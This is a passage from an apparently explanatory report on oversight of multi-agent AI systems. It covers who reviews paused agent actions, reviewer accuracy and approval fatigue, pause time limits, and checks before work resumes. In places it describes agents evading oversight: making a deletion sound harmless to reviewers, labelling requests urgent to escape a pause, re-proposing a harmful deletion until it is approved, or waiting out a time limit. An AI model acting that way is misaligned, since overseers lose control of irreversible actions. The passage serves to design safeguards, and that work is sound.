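A reviewer may be allowed to release the paused action, cancel it, replace it with another, or pass the decision to someone else. These powers carry different risks. A lawyer who wrongly cancels the deletion leaves the old table in place, but one who replaces the deletion with a new command could cause damage that no agent has had a chance to notice.

Existing products let a reviewer replace a proposed action. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes two kinds of human approval in Amazon's Bedrock Agents. In the first, a person confirms the proposed action. In the second, the person can change its details or add context before it runs. The second would let the lawyer turn the deletion into a transfer to an archive, but she might not know that the archive is in a country where the company may not store the data. This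 is why, as stated earlier, a replacement must go back to the agents as a new proposal.

Passing the decision on should leave the pause in force. Otherwise, a reviewer who admits to being unsure would release the deletion.

### What happens when reviewers can replace decisions

*Who May Overrule the Agent?* measured how much damage a reviewer can do when it has the power to replace an agent's choice. In each task, an agent proposed one of seven options, and a reviewer with the same information recommended one. The best choice was the option with the greatest benefit among those that met a fixed constraint.

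The experiment applied two rules to the same recommendations:

- Under broad override, the reviewer's recommendation became the final decision whenever the system could read it.
- Under the evidence gate, the recommendation replaced the proposal only if the reviewer correctly showed that the proposal broke the constraint and the replacement did not. A program checked this against the task data.

The first set of 96 tasks involved policies that affected seven groups, one of which had special protection. The second set of 96 involved portfolios of public projects with limits on cost or coverage. For each task, the experiment supplied a proposal that was already the best, one that broke the constraint, and one that was acceptable but not the best. The table shows, in percentage points, how much the evidence gate changed the share of best decisions compared with broad override.

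| Original proposal | Policies, Qwen | Policies, Mistral | Portfolios, Qwen | Portfolios, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already the best | +88.5 | +88.5 | +59.4 | +40.6 |
| Broke the constraint | 0 | 0 | −2.1 | 0 |
| Acceptable but not the best | −2.1 | −6.3 | −51.0 | −87.5 |

With broad override, each model replaced 85 of the 96 best policies with worse ones. The gate prevented all of these changes because a correct proposal breaks no constraint. However, it also prevented improvements to acceptable proposals. This hardly mattered for the policies, where the reviewers rarely found the best option anyway, but it made the portfolio results much worse.

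Which rule is better depends on how good the original proposals are. If *π* is the share of each kind of proposal and *δ* is the gate's effect on it, the overall effect is

Δ = *π*(best) × *δ*(best) + *π*(violating) × *δ*(violating) + *π*(improvable) × *δ*(improvable).

If no portfolio breaks a constraint, then with Qwen as reviewer the gate is better when more than 46% of the proposals are already the best. With Mistral as reviewer, the threshold is 68%. For the policies, the thresholds are 2% with Qwen and 7% with Mistral.

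The reviewers did much better in an earlier test where only one option satisfied the constraint. In that test, 94% of Qwen's final decisions and 96% of Mistral's were right under broad override. This suggests that the models could recognise a violation but struggled to choose among several acceptable options. A reviewer's job is easier if the company asks it only whether the deletion breaks a duty, and leaves the planner to find the best way to retire the old table.

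#### The option to escalate

In a further experiment, the reviewer had to choose explicitly whether to keep the proposal, replace it or escalate the decision. Each model did 144 reviews, covering all three kinds of proposal for 48 of the policy tasks.

Given the same menu of choices, Qwen became passive while Mistral intervened as readily as before, and neither model ever escalated. Qwen kept all 48 of the best proposals, but also 19 of the 48 that broke the constraint. Mistral repaired 47 of the 48 violations, but it also replaced all 48 of the best proposals with worse ones, three of which broke the constraint.

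The task design partly explains the lack of escalation. The instructions reserved escalation for comparisons that the reviewer could not verify, and every task included the information needed to find the answer. A model might escalate more readily if the crucial document were missing. But Mistral's confident errors show that a company can't rely on a reviewer to recognise when a dispute is beyond its ability. The harness should apply some fixed rules, such as sending any dispute about a legal duty to the lawyer.

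Escalating or failing to satisfy the evidence gate would also have left the original proposal in force in this experiment. A stop trigger needs to keep the deletion paused in both cases, because a reviewer who cannot tell whether the notice covers the table has not shown that deleting the table is safe.

The numbers may not apply to stronger systems, because both reviewers, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B, were small, compressed open models. Real decisions also rarely come as a table of seven options.

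### A separate agent that checks actions first

In *No Action Without a NOD*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested a reviewer with narrower powers in a simulated customer-service system with three agents. The Navigator keeps a record of what the customer wants and what remains to be done. The Operator talks to the customer and proposes actions. The Director reviews every action that would change an order or anything else outside the conversation. It can approve the action, send it back for revision or abort it, but it cannot carry out an alternative itself.

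This is an approval gate, since the Director reviews these actions even when nobody objects. The results still help in choosing who reviews a pause. The Director was GPT-5.1, and the other two agents ran on one of six smaller open models. Yang and colleagues measured success rate (the share of tasks completed correctly) and precision (the share of executed critical actions that were correct). The table averages their results over the six models.

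| Method | Retail success | Retail precision | Airline success | Airline precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 41% | 79% | 34% | 81% |
| Single agent that reviews its own work | 38% | 80% | 38% | 83% |
| Single agent that abstains when unsure | 29% | 85% | 37% | 88% |
| Three agents that propose and vote | 39% | 81% | 36% | 82% |
| AutoGen, with a solver, verifier and finaliser | 39% | 79% | 38% | 85% |
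| Director on the same model as the others | 47% | 82% | 40% | 90% |
| GPT-5.1 Director that can revise but not abort | 55% | 82% | 45% | 90% |
| Full system | 55% | 88% | 44% | 92% |

The full system beat all five baselines on average, but only part of the gain came from the Director, its reviewer. On the four Qwen models, the Navigator's record alone raised retail success from 41% to 50%, and adding the Director raised it to 53%. The record alone barely changed precision, but the full system raised it from 77% to 87%. The Director therefore helped mainly by preventing wrong actions, which is also the purpose of a stop trigger.

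The Director's strength also mattered, since retail success was about eight points lower than in the full system when the same small model filled all three roles. With GPT-5.1 in every role, the three-role system still did better than a single GPT-5.1 agent, with retail success of 69% against 61% and precision of 92% against 87%. A separate reviewer can therefore help even when it uses the same model as the proposing agent and probably misses many of the same errors.

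In another test, GPT-5.1 rebuilt the Navigator's record at the points where it would have asked for a revision, but it did not identify the proposed action as wrong. This produced only small gains. A reviewer should therefore explain why it rejected an action, so that the planner can propose a better one.

Stricter instructions made the Director abort more actions. Precision rose, but success on retail tasks fell. On airline tasks, the moderate setting had the highest success rate. The Director also missed early mistakes. Of the retail runs it aborted, 94% already contained a wrong critical action.

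GPT-5.1 also classified the causes of failure. By its count, the full system failed by breaking company policy in 9.2% of retail runs, compared with 20.6% for a single agent. In the airline tasks, the figures were 10.5% and 31.7%. Using the same model as reviewer and judge could bias these figures, though Yang and colleagues agreed with 91 of the 100 classifications they checked by hand. The Director could check for policy violations because it had the policies, but it would lack the information it needed to review the deletion if the Navigator's record left out the preservation notice.

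### When the agent asks and when the human checks

A human reviewer has limited time, so the company needs to decide which actions the reviewer should check. Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, model this as a choice by two players at every step. The agent either acts on its own ("play") or defers to the human ("ask"), and at the same time the human either trusts the agent or oversees it. Oversight takes effect only if the agent asks and the human oversees, in which case the human can approve the action, change it or shut the system down.

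In the version they test, both players receive the same reward. They lose *λ* for an unsafe action, *a* when the agent asks and *h* when the human oversees. For a single action that is unsafe with probability *p*, and assuming that oversight always prevents the harm, the expected rewards are:

| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acts | −*λp* | −*λp* − *h* |
| Agent asks | −*λp* − *a* | −*a* − *h* |

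Asking and overseeing together are better than simply acting when

*λp* > *a* + *h*.

In one experiment, *λ* is 50 and the other two costs are 0.1 each. If later steps are ignored, the human should review any action with more than a 0.4% chance of being unsafe.

But the table also shows that the two players can get stuck without oversight, even when the action is dangerous. If the human always trusts the agent, the agent gains nothing by asking, and if the agent never asks, the human gains nothing by overseeing, so neither can improve matters alone. Overman and Bayati prove that a safe equilibrium with as little oversight as possible exists whenever any safe pair of policies does, but this doesn't guarantee that learning will always find it.

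They also give conditions under which an agent's wish for independence cannot hurt the human. Suppose the agent's value is Φ + *U*(agent) and the human's is Φ + *U*(human), where Φ is a shared quantity and the agent cannot affect its own *U*. If the agent gains by acting instead of asking, Φ must have risen. The human's value can then fall only if *U*(human) falls, and Overman and Bayati assume that it doesn't. That assumption excludes, for example, a lawyer who earns a fee for every question the agent asks. The guarantee also fails if the database agent cares about finishing the migration in a way that the company does not.

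In their main experiment, Overman and Bayati trained two copies of a 30-billion-parameter model on tasks such as giving guests access to a smart lock. One copy played the agent and the other the human. After training, the agent asked at 99.4% of risky steps and 3.9% of safe ones, and the simulated human oversaw 99.8% of risky steps and 2.7% of safe ones. The training rewards made oversight worthwhile at risky steps, and the simulated human never tired, so the experiment tests whether two models can learn to coordinate and does not predict how a lawyer would behave.

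A stop trigger offers a way out of the trap because it lets the auditor demand a review that the database agent has not requested. The lawyer then has a reason to be available even if the database agent never asks. Overman and Bayati exclude this kind of forced intervention in order to study when an agent would defer voluntarily.

### How carefully people review

People who use coding agents already review many actions by answering permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of these prompts. That rate could be appropriate if nearly all the commands are safe. To test how people respond to an unsafe one, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command.

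The testers rejected the command only 13.6% of the time, while Anthropic's automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline is a sign of approval fatigue, in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. The testers caught only six commands that the classifier missed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%.

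These results come from a company's study of its own product, and the testers were not protecting their own work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems, which would include the deletion. Its users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. Some may just want a different plan, but people do not seem to approve everything automatically.

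In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through 18 simulated actions in everyday tasks, seven of which went beyond their requests. About 40% of the unrequested actions went through when participants approved each action separately, compared with about 46% when a model reviewed them and 60% when participants had set their own rules in advance.

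The two studies differ in how often a reviewer meets a bad action. More than a third of Yan's actions were unrequested, while Anthropic's testers had one dangerous command in a whole session. Reviewing pauses under the any-one rule could resemble Anthropic's study, since only about 1% of the pauses in the earlier example held a harmful action. If the lawyer caught only 13.6% of harmful deletions, the auditor's threshold for objecting would rise from a 0.4% chance of harm to about 3%. At 5%, it would be about 8%. (Both figures use the earlier costs of $200 for a needless pause and $50,000 for a harmful deletion, and assume that she never cancels a good one.)

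*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) illustrates the problem with two systems, one that sends a reviewer five actions a day and one that sends 500. The second nominally has more oversight, but its reviewer may approve a malicious action out of habit. But fewer prompts do not guarantee better decisions. In Yan's study, participants with their own rules saw about 11 prompts instead of 18 and still let more unrequested actions through. Most of their rules told the system to ask them each time, and they approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that ran.

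#### Relying too much or too little on the machine

A reviewer who reads a model's recommendation may follow it even when it is wrong, which researchers call automation bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants, who corrected fewer AI errors when doing so took extra effort or when they had a favourable view of AI. If the lawyer can approve a deletion with one click but must fill in a form to reject it, the lawyer will probably approve more deletions.

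People can also err by rejecting correct advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the public with a sample from the US Military Academy. The rate of following wrong advice was 9.0% in one group and 3.9% in the other, and both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. A lawyer with this tendency would dismiss sound objections from the auditor, or cancel deletions the database agent had justified well.

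Expertise seems to reduce automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of the bias in nine studies and none in four. The four without it all gave experts realistic tasks. Among the nine, the evidence was much weaker in studies that did the same, and many of the rest used paid online workers with no stake in the answer. This favours sending a legal question to a lawyer rather than to whoever is supervising the agents, provided the lawyer has time to read the pause notice.

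### What the reviewer needs to see

A reviewer may not be able to tell from a command what it will do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine even if the script contains code that deletes files. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with human review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, users had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31, the approval prompt showed the command but not its effect on the files (some cases involved both).

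The lawyer should therefore see a plain description of the effect above the exact command: "This permanently deletes the old customer table, including the only known copy of its edit history." The harness should generate as much of the description as it can from the database, because an agent seeking approval for the deletion could make it sound harmless. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus* notes that Google DeepMind expects attackers to exploit reviewers with reassuring summaries.

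The central difficulty in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) is that the information needed to judge an action may not be in the action itself, so even a clear description can leave out what makes it wrong. Deleting an old table is normal at the end of a migration, but here the lawsuit makes it a problem. The lawyer needs the auditor's notice, the tester's report, the coder's account of what it left out and the database agent's reply. She should also know which agents had read the auditor's objection before they agreed with it.

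*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, recommends that permission prompts show whether the user can undo an action. For the deletion, the prompt would state whether a backup contains the edit history, who can restore it and how long the backup will be kept. The page should also show what the pause is delaying, so that the lawyer doesn't think the whole migration has stopped.

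The lawyer should read this evidence before seeing any model's recommendation, and approving the deletion should take as much effort as rejecting it. Requiring a short written reason for either choice would slow down reflexive approval and give the planner information it can use. The company could also occasionally send her a plainly wrong deletion, blocked from running, to measure whether she is still paying attention.

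### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

*Article 14* of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design the AI systems it classifies as high-risk so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse the system's output. They must also be able to halt the system in a safe state, using the stop button described earlier or a similar method.

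The article requires a second reviewer only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. An organisation may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. According to the Act's explanatory notes, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the two people may include the system's operator. The second person may therefore be the only reviewer with no part in running the system.

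These duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The new date is 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include biometric identification, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's text of *Article 113*. For high-risk systems built into products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a leasing industry federation. The Commission's text marks the amendment's changes and shows none in Article 14.

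Article 14 assigns oversight to "natural persons", meaning human beings, and requires that they be able to intervene. It does not mention stops by another AI. A provider could add a stop trigger to a high-risk system as an extra safeguard, but the auditor's ability to pause the database agent would not satisfy the requirement that a person be able to interrupt the system. A third agent's review would not count as human oversight either. The customer migration would probably fall outside the article, because moving a company's records is not in itself a high-risk use. The company could then choose any of the five reviewers.

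## How long a pause may last, and how repeated stops are limited

The lawyer may be in court all day before she can settle the dispute over the deletion, so the harness needs a rule for the meantime. A pause that lasts until somebody decides gives the auditor a veto if nobody does. If the pause instead ends after 24 hours and the deletion then runs, the objection has only delayed the harm, and an agent trying to delete the table just has to wait.

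### Cancel, proceed or pass on

When a pause expires, the system can by default cancel the action, let it proceed or pass it to another reviewer. Cancelling the deletion keeps the old table in place but leaves the objection unresolved, so the planner may propose the deletion again and the auditor may object again. If the lawyer is still busy, the repeated 24-hour pauses amount to a veto. A request that has already expired once should therefore go to the front of the queue or to a different reviewer.

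If the deletion is allowed to proceed, it runs because nobody reviewed it. Passing it to the next reviewer keeps the table safe, but can produce a decision only if that reviewer is available. The last reviewer on the list may be asleep, so the designer eventually has to choose between cancelling the deletion and letting it proceed.

The best default depends on whether the company can undo the action and how much harm a delay would do. The deletion is irreversible but can easily wait. An urgent security patch can be undone, but delaying it is risky. Suppose the new database has a flaw that lets outsiders read customer records, and attackers already know about it. The database agent asks to install the software maker's patch, but the tester objects because the patch failed one of its billing tests.

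The next table compares the defaults using invented figures:

- The deletion has a 20% chance of destroying evidence, which would cost $50,000. Cancelling a harmless deletion costs $1,000, and each hour of delay costs $2.
- The patch has a 10% chance of breaking the billing system, which would cost $5,000 to put right. Each hour without the patch carries a 1% chance of a break-in that would cost $200,000.

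| If time runs out | Expected cost for the deletion | Expected cost for the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel | $800 | About $43,000, if a day passes before the next attempt |
| Proceed | $10,000 | $500 |
| Pass on | About $50 for another day | About $2,000 for another hour |

The last row assumes that the next reviewer decides correctly within that time, and excludes the reviewer's pay. Passing the deletion to the next reviewer is the cheapest choice, and cancelling it is the next cheapest. The patch should proceed, because an hour's wait costs four times as much as the expected damage from a bad patch.

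The same figures show how long each pause is worth having. If an action has a probability *p* of causing a loss *L*, a correct review saves *pL* on average. If delay costs *h* an hour, the pause is worthwhile for at most

*T* = *pL* / *h*

hours. This is 5,000 hours for the deletion, or nearly seven months, and 15 minutes for the patch. A legal deadline for erasing the data would shorten the first figure, because the cost of delay would jump when the deadline passed.

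The company can sometimes allow a longer pause by making the delay less harmful. If taking the database off the public internet reduced the cost of delay to $50 an hour, the company could afford to pause the patch for up to ten hours.

Some actions are both urgent and irreversible. For example, a payment might be due today to a supplier whose bank details changed yesterday. If the auditor suspects fraud, proceeding could lose the money for good, but cancelling could stop a delivery that the company needs tomorrow. Neither default is safe, so the harness should pass the payment quickly to a person on call. By contrast, renaming a column in a test database can wait and is easy to undo, so the harness can let it proceed by default to save the reviewer's time, though cancelling would also be acceptable.

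Designers should set the default for each kind of action in advance. If the database agent could label its own requests as urgent, it could escape any pause by calling the deletion a patch. The harness can check such labels, for instance by requiring the software maker's digital signature on any patch that proceeds by default.

### How the queue sets the real length

How long a pause usually lasts depends on how many other pauses are waiting for the same reviewer, and a 24-hour limit determines only when the default applies.

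Imagine a reviewer who works without breaks and clears six pauses an hour on average. Pauses arrive at random, at an average rate of *λ* an hour, and the time each review takes also varies at random. In the standard queueing model for this case, the mean time from objection to decision is

1 / (6 − *λ*) hours,

including the review itself. The next table uses the 9.6% false-alarm rate calculated earlier for five agents under the any-one rule. Harmful actions are too rare to make much difference to the queue.

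| Actions an hour | Pauses an hour | Mean time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.9 | 15 minutes |
| 40 | 3.8 | 28 minutes |
| 50 | 4.8 | 50 minutes |
| 60 | 5.8 | 4¼ hours |
| 63 | 6.1 | The queue never clears |

Going from 40 to 60 actions an hour increases the work by half but makes the average pause nine times as long. The model somewhat overstates the average pause if reviews all take similar amounts of time. If every review took exactly ten minutes, the average pause at 60 actions an hour would be about 2.2 hours.

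Many pauses last longer than the average. In this model, the chance that a pause is still undecided after *t* hours is e^(−(6 − *λ*)*t*). At 60 actions an hour, that is about 39% after four hours. If the harness let undecided actions proceed after four hours, many contested actions would run without a decision, and the queue would shorten only because those actions had skipped review. An attacker could cause the same failure in a quieter system by provoking objections to harmless actions until the reviewer fell behind.

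Near this limit, a little extra capacity has a large effect. At 60 actions an hour, a second reviewer of the same speed would cut the mean from four and a quarter hours to 13 minutes. With a single reviewer, requiring two objections would cut it to about 10 minutes, but the system would then miss most harms that only one agent can see.

Reviewing urgent pauses first can shorten them. If a tenth of the pauses are urgent and the reviewer drops other work for them, they last 11 minutes on average, within the patch's 15-minute limit. The other pauses then average 4.7 hours instead of 4.25.

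A human reviewer may also be off work when a pause begins. If the auditor objects at 6 p.m. on a Friday, the lawyer may not open the case until 9 a.m. on Monday, 63 hours later, and a 24-hour limit will have expired on Saturday. The company could count only working hours for the deletion, but it needs somebody on call for the patch.

### Suspending first and deciding later

Governments and courts also let one party pause another's action before anyone has decided who is right. In US federal procurement, a company that loses a contract can protest to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress. A protest filed in time generally stops the purchasing agency from awarding the contract or the winner from working on it.

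GAO must decide almost every case within 100 days, or within 65 under an express option for suitable cases, according to its letter to Congress (GAO, 2025). From fiscal year 2015 to 2024, the cases it classed as "developed" took 78 days on average and the rest took 23.

The 100-day limit applies to GAO's decision and only indirectly to the suspension. The statute, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, bars suspended work from resuming while the protest is pending. During the government shutdown from 1 October to 12 November 2025, GAO stopped handling protests and extended its deadlines by up to 43 days, according to the National Law Review's *GAO’s FY 2026 Bid Protest Report*. A suspension in one of the 249 affected cases could therefore have lasted well over 100 days. A stop trigger would have the same weakness whenever its reviewer was away, unless it had a default outcome for when time ran out.

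The law lets the agency override the suspension if the official in charge of the purchase finds in writing that performing the contract is in the best interests of the United States, or that urgent and compelling circumstances do not permit waiting for GAO. Before the award, only urgency is sufficient.

Companies can challenge an override in court. Darby's *Comprehensive Health Servs., LLC v. United States* describes a 2020 case in which the court accepted an override by FEMA, the federal disaster agency, during the COVID-19 pandemic. But in *Supreme Foodservice GmbH v. The United States* (2013), the U.S. Court of Federal Claims found no immediate threat to health, safety or welfare to support a claim of urgency.

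A similar rule would let a named employee release the patch after writing down why it could not wait. The database agent should not have this power over its own request. The tester's objection would remain open, so the reviewer could still order the patch's removal.

In fiscal year 2026, GAO upheld 43 of the 412 protests it decided on the merits, or 10%. That is the lowest rate in annual reports going back to fiscal year 2001, according to Crowell & Moring's *2026 GAO Bid Protest Annual Report* (2026). But protesters obtained some form of relief in about 50% of cases, because agencies often change course before GAO decides.

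An auditor's record could be misleading in the same way. If the database agent withdraws its request whenever the auditor is clearly right, and the company doesn't review those cases, the lawyer will see mostly weak objections and reject them. A useful auditor would then have a low success rate and appear to raise needless objections.

Without a pause, an objection can be upheld and still not help the objector, as a dispute over satellite terminals shows. ATP Gov protested when the US Air Force chose a rival whose terminal lacked a required certification. ATP had filed too late for the automatic suspension, so the rival kept working. GAO upheld the protest in December 2024 and recommended that the Air Force either reevaluate the offers or change its requirements and invite new ones. GAO (2025) reported to Congress that the Air Force refused because of the cost and delay, and agreed to pay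 only the costs of the protest. Nobody disputed that ATP had been right, but GAO concluded that the company had no effective relief.

A temporary restraining order, unlike a bid protest, has a fixed end. Under Rule 65 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge may issue one without notice to the other side if sworn facts show that immediate and irreparable harm would occur before that side could be heard. Such an order lasts at most 14 days, unless the judge extends it for good cause or the restrained party consents to a longer extension. That party can also give two days' notice and ask the judge to lift the order.

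The short limit makes sense because the judge has heard only one side. By the same reasoning, the auditor's message alone might justify a pause of a few hours, and the reviewer could be required to read the database agent's reply before extending it. But when a restraining order expires, the restrained party may act. Letting the deletion go ahead when the pause expires would be too dangerous, because the auditor cannot make the lawyer hold a hearing in time.

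Some blockchain systems also use pauses that end by themselves. Lido, a service that pools people's cryptocurrency to earn rewards, has an emergency pause called GateSeal. It lets a committee pause certain smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain) for a fixed number of days. Holders of Lido's voting tokens can use this time to agree on a repair. If they do nothing, the contracts start working again.

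Each GateSeal works only once and expires on a set date, so the committee can't keep users' money locked up by using the same seal again. But an attacker could provoke a false emergency and then attack once the committee has used its last seal.

### Limits on an agent that keeps objecting

An agent could get around a time limit by objecting again whenever a pause expired. If each of the five agents could start a new 24-hour pause on the deletion, they could take turns and delay it for five days without a decision. The time limit should therefore apply to the action, and later objections should add evidence to the open case but not extend the pause.

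#### Quotas

GateSeal has the strictest possible quota, one pause per seal. A quota for the auditor is harder to set because even an honest agent makes mistakes. With a false-alarm rate of 2% and 40 actions an hour, the auditor would raise about 19 false alarms a day. If it were limited to five stops, it would use them up in about six hours and have none left for a harmful deletion later that day. An attacker who knew the quota could exhaust it sooner with harmless actions that looked suspicious.

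A milder rule would let further stops take effect but put them at the back of the queue. The deletion would still wait for a decision, but so would any harmless actions the auditor had paused by mistake.

#### Charges for failed objections

GAO charges $500 to file a protest. A newer US rule concerns incumbents, the companies that hold the current contract when the government chooses its next supplier. An incumbent that loses can benefit from a suspension because the agency may extend its old contract in the meantime. Washington Technology's *Incumbents face new risks in filing bid protests under 2026 NDAA* (2025) describes a feeling in the market that some incumbents protest for this reason, but doesn't claim that they do.

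A defence law signed in December 2025 directs the Defense Department to write rules allowing it to withhold up to 5% of payments to an incumbent contractor whose contract is extended during its bid protest. Harrison (2026), in *Section 875 of the FY2026 NDAA*, explains that the incumbent forfeits the money only if the Government Accountability Office (GAO) dismisses the protest for lacking any reasonable legal or factual basis. He adds that the law leaves some cases unclear, such as a protest with one baseless argument and one that succeeds.

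Bartolanzo and Dolman argue in *The 5 Percent Squeeze* that even this narrow penalty could deter legitimate protests. GAO had warned Congress that penalties for failed protests could have this effect, particularly on small businesses. The Defense Department had told GAO that the costs of a similar measure would outweigh its benefits.

For an AI agent, the charge could be a penalty in training or a smaller budget for its work. Suppose the auditor treats a charge of *K* for each rejected objection as an additional cost. Using the earlier costs of *C* for a needless pause and *L* for a harmful action, it will object only if the probability of harm is greater than

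(*C* + *K*) / (*C* + *K* + *L*).

With *C* = $200, *L* = $50,000 and *K* = $1,000, the threshold rises from 0.4% to 2.3%. The auditor would therefore not object to a deletion with a 2% chance of destroying evidence, even though objecting would save the company about $800 on average.

Penalizing only baseless objections does much less damage. If the reviewer mistakes 2% of the auditor's reasonable objections for baseless ones, the threshold rises only to 0.44%.

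The company would need a definition of "baseless". In its 2025 letter, GAO proposed requiring credible allegations that are supported by evidence and would probably establish a violation if nobody contradicted them. Crowell & Moring found no sign that the stricter standard had significantly increased dismissals in its first full year. A reviewer could apply GAO's standard to the auditor's stop by checking whether the preservation notice exists and whether it would protect the table if the auditor had read it correctly. An agent with only a suspicious line in a log could also pass if the line supported its concern.

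An agent may stop pursuing an objection it raised. In the timetable published by GAO (2019), the agency must respond to a protest by day 30, and GAO dismisses the case if the protester files no comments by day 40. A harness could likewise end a pause if the auditor did not answer the database agent's reply by a set deadline. The harness should first check that the auditor is still running, because it might have failed to answer due to a crash.

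#### Narrower powers

If the auditor's objections are repeatedly rejected, a company could let it pause single actions but not whole agents, or allow it to object only on legal grounds. However, a run of rejected objections is weak evidence that the auditor is faulty. At the earlier error rates, if one action in 1,000 is harmful, only 3.4% of an honest auditor's objections would be correct, and it would have a 71% chance of being wrong ten times in a row.

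How often an agent objects is a better sign. If the auditor objects to 20 of 100 actions when two would be normal, it may be faulty, or it may have found a real problem that affects many actions. Someone should find out which before restricting the auditor.

The company should also keep a separate record for each type of objection. An auditor that is often wrong about the coder's scripts may still be the only agent that can read the preservation notice. If it lost the right to object on legal grounds because of its poor record on scripts, the deletion would go through.

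#### No second hearing without new evidence

Repeated reviews give a persistent agent more chances to benefit from a mistake. Suppose the lawyer wrongly cancels 5% of harmless actions and wrongly approves 20% of harmful deletions, and her mistakes are independent. An agent that can object to a harmless action ten times then has a 40% chance of getting it cancelled, and an agent that proposes a harmful deletion five times has a 67% chance of getting it approved. The company should therefore require any agent that wants a decision reconsidered to give the lawyer new evidence.

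This rule can make a mistake permanent. If the lawyer overlooked a page of the auditor's notice, the auditor would have nothing new to send her. "New evidence" should include evidence that the reviewer had but didn't consider. A faulty agent could also raise a poor objection to the deletion first, and the rejection of that objection could block the auditor's better one. To prevent this, a decision should settle only the grounds and evidence that the reviewer examined, leaving other agents free to raise different ones.

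No published experiment appears to have tested quotas, charges, narrower powers or bans on reopening with AI agents that can pause one another's actions. Such an experiment would need agents with justified objections as well as faulty ones, because a limit can eliminate false alarms by preventing all agents from objecting.

### Checking again before work resumes

Suppose the lawyer approves the deletion because a backup contains the full edit history. But the company keeps each backup for only seven days, and the pause has lasted ten. If the harness carries out the deletion without checking that the backup still exists, it will destroy the only remaining copy, and the lawyer never meant to approve that.

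Before the deletion resumes, the harness needs to check several things besides whether the command has already run:

- **The data.** Somebody may have added records to the old table, or the new database may have lost some. The backup must still exist, and the company must be able to restore it.
- **The permissions.** The database agent may have lost its right to delete customer tables during the pause. The lawyer may also have handed the case to a colleague who withdrew her approval.
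- **Other agents' plans.** The tester may have started using the old table to trace an error, or the planner may have decided to return to the old database.
- **The legal position.** A second preservation notice may have arrived, even if the first one did not cover the table.

A program can check whether records and permissions have changed since the lawyer saw them. It is less likely to detect that another agent has begun to depend on the table, so the harness should announce the deletion shortly before it runs. The tester could then object because of the new dependency, but the auditor could not reopen the argument about the old notice.

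The results of the checks must also still be true when the table is deleted. If a program checks the table at 9:00 and deletes it at 9:05, the coder could add a record in between. Many databases let a program lock a table while it checks and deletes it, so no other agent can change it. The program cannot lock the legal department's files this way, so it should check for new notices last.

If every change sent the deletion back to the lawyer, an agent could keep it paused by making a trivial edit to the table every hour. To prevent this, she could list the facts her decision depends on, such as the backup and the absence of another notice, and the harness could ignore changes that don't affect those facts.

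Returned cases add to the reviewer's queue. At 60 actions an hour, the average pause lasts four and a quarter hours. If there is a 1% chance each hour that an important fact changes, about 4% of cases will need another review. This would bring pauses to about six an hour, the point at which the reviewer can no longer keep up. The harness can avoid many of these returns by updating the evidence when the lawyer opens the case, so that she doesn't rely on evidence the auditor collected hours earlier.
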